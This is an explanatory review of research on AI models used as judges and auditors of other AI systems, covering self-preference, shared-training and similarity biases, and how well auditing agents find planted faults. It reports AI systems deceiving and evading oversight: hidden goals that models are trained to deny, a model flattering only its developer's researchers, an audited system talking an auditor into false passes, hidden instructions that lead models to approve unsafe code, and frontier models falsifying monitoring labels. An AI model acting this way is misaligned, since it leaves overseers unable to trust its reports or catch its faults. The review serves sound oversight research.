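Researchers have mostly studied the question of relatedness by using language models to judge other models' answers. If a judge gives its own answers higher scores, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) distinguished these explanations by comparing the judges' scores with human ones. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated every answer, and the same nine models then judged the answers.

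GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. The self-preference was comparable to a score difference of 0.02, when most scores lay between 0.9 and 1. That is small, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bias of that size could change which model ranks first, but it would change a pass into a fail only for a model close to the pass mark.

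Not all AI judges favour their own answers. Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *UDA* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other judges did. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and all of them showed some self-preference.

Some of a model's apparent bias toward its own answers may be confusion. A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge picks the other model's answer as often as it picked its own, self-preference can't be the explanation.

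They applied the check to four earlier studies, and only 51 per cent of the findings remained statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, the judge Qwen 2.5 7B had given its own inferior answers an average 37.6 per cent chance of being better, but only 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For the larger Qwen 2.5 32B, 11.9 points remained, and for three smaller Qwen models, none did. *Play Favorites* found a similar pattern among the Claude models, where the strongest had a clear bias and the weaker ones had almost none. Auditors will usually want the strongest judge available, so this pattern is more worrying than the average suggests.

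A model's accuracy as an auditor also depends on whether it rates code in a fresh conversation or in the one where it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write fixes for software and then rate them. When a model saw the code in a fresh conversation, it had a 99 per cent chance of rating a working fix above a broken one. The figure fell to 92 per cent when the rating came one turn after the model wrote the code, and to 89 per cent when it came in the same reply. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in the files.

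Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias depended on the code appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, and was strongest when the model had just written it. A developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of old examples can therefore overestimate how well the monitor will work. Auditors can easily counter this bias by copying the record into a new conversation instead of asking an agent at the end of its work whether it did anything risky.

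### Judges with shared training or shared mistakes

Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem if the two models learned from the same material. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the trained copies against each other.

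The score is the percentage by which a student model's win rate, when its own teacher is the judge, exceeds its average win rate across both judges. A student that won 60 per cent of comparisons judged by its teacher and 40 per cent of those judged by the other model would average 50 per cent and score 20 per cent. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the teachers and judges, scores averaged 23.6 per cent for one kind of student and 27.9 per cent for the other. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they were close to zero. Developers seldom disclose what they trained their models on, so an auditor may not know which of these cases applies.

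In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. They measured similarity by how much more often two models make the same mistakes than chance would produce, given their accuracy. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41.

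Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble each other partly by being right, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it worse.

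Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, choosing a judge from a rival company will provide less independence each year. The models in these experiments are now old, and the effects may differ in size in current ones, but checking for shared mistakes before choosing a judge should still help.

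### An auditor that changed its verdict

An auditor with no relation to the system it audits can still defer to it. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment, not peer-reviewed, in which one AI system made a decision and another audited it. The 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosing a model's weaknesses. In each case, the first system had some acceptable evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy.

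In one case, a model passed its overall launch threshold but performed badly for a group of small-business customers. Under the policy, such a weakness mattered unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved way of dealing with it. The auditor correctly objected. The audited system then conceded the weakness, but argued that certification with a disclosure was reasonable and suggested leaving the problem to later testing.

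In about one case in eight, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant after such a reply, often with caveats, although it had received no new evidence. None of the 25 cases in which the audited system couldn't reply ended in a false pass. When the experimenter reminded the auditor to rely on evidence and not on confidence or polish, false passes caused by persuasion fell from 12 to 4 per cent. Most of the remaining false passes involved disclosures about models, especially where the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and answer the exact point the auditor had left open.

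These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary audits, because the author made every case borderline. The evidence was always insufficient, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder would make an auditor reject good explanations. The article doesn't name the models, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The group without replies had only 25 cases. If the groups with and without the reminder were the same size, the fall from 12 to 4 per cent was a fall from three cases to one.

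The result is still plausible, and human auditors face the same problem when a client explains away a finding. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor that has called a requirement unsupported should pass the case only if it receives evidence for that requirement or explains why the requirement no longer applies. The article admits this rule may be too strict, because a good argument can change what existing facts mean. A regulator could at least require auditors to keep the first verdict, the reply and the final verdict together, so a reader can see what changed the auditor's conclusion.

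### Anthropic's auditing agents

Bias matters less if the auditor can't find the fault. In 2025 Anthropic tested three AI agents on models with faults planted by its researchers. The first agent found the goal that one model had been trained to hide in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies at once and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent.

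The second agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Treutlein and colleagues also needed a human reader when they tested for saboteurs in January 2026.

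The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and updated it in January 2026 to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Bloom, released between those dates, generates tests for whatever trait a researcher chooses. Outsiders can run open-source tools and read their instructions, so it matters less that a developer wrote the tools. But developers can also train their models to pass a public test.

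*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial, followed in March 2026. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation, and more than half the time with the best tools. The scoring was generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In a real audit, people given ten possible faults would have to rule out at least nine.

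One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only enthusiastic feedback and behave normally with everyone else. The agent usually missed it until it had a tool that wrote messages from many kinds of user, some of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. Tools that could expose a fault often helped little, because the agent used them only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or failed to recognise the evidence.

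Like Bowman's score in the saboteur game, these rates measure skill, not honesty. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include frontier models falsifying the labels used in AI monitoring, so auditors can't assume a program is honest.

### Whether judge and judged must be separate

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) makes a philosophical case for separation that goes further than the experiments. It argues that a system can't govern itself in any meaningful sense, just as a football team can't referee its own match. Even if a developer's internal checks caught every harmful output, outsiders couldn't verify this, because the checks and the system share an owner and would tend to fail together. The paper proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users, run by a body that doesn't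 answer to the developer. Every message and action would pass through this layer before taking effect.

Sawaf's point about verification is strong, but he goes too far in claiming that self-checks must fail whenever the system does. In the software experiment, the model judged its own code almost perfectly once it saw the code in a fresh conversation. His examples from other fields, such as accounting, show that separation is necessary but not that it is enough. Arthur Andersen was separate from Enron, and its audits still failed. The body running his layer would also need money, staff and someone to check it. He offers a design but no tests of how it would perform.

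The practical objection to a separate judge is that it may be weaker and miss more faults. The strongest models often belong to the companies under audit, and *Play Favorites* found that stronger judges agreed better with human raters even though some of them favoured their own answers. Sawaf replies that skill can't substitute for independence, because even a brilliant auditor who works for the company can't give outsiders an independent check. That is true, but an independent auditor that misses a dangerous fault doesn't protect outsiders either.

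Outside auditors can run the developer's strongest model themselves, with their own instructions, then repeat the work with another company's model. In a similar exercise in mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Each company had a reason to look for faults in a rival's models, but also a reason to be gentle, since the rival was testing its models too.

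Suppose the developer's model finds 75 of 100 serious faults, and a weaker, separate model finds 60. If the faults they miss are unrelated, the weaker model finds 15 of the 25 that the stronger one missed. The two would disagree about 45 faults, and people with limited reading time could focus on those disagreements. Both models would miss ten faults, or more if they tend to miss the same ones, and an auditor could find those only by having people read a random sample of the records that both models passed.
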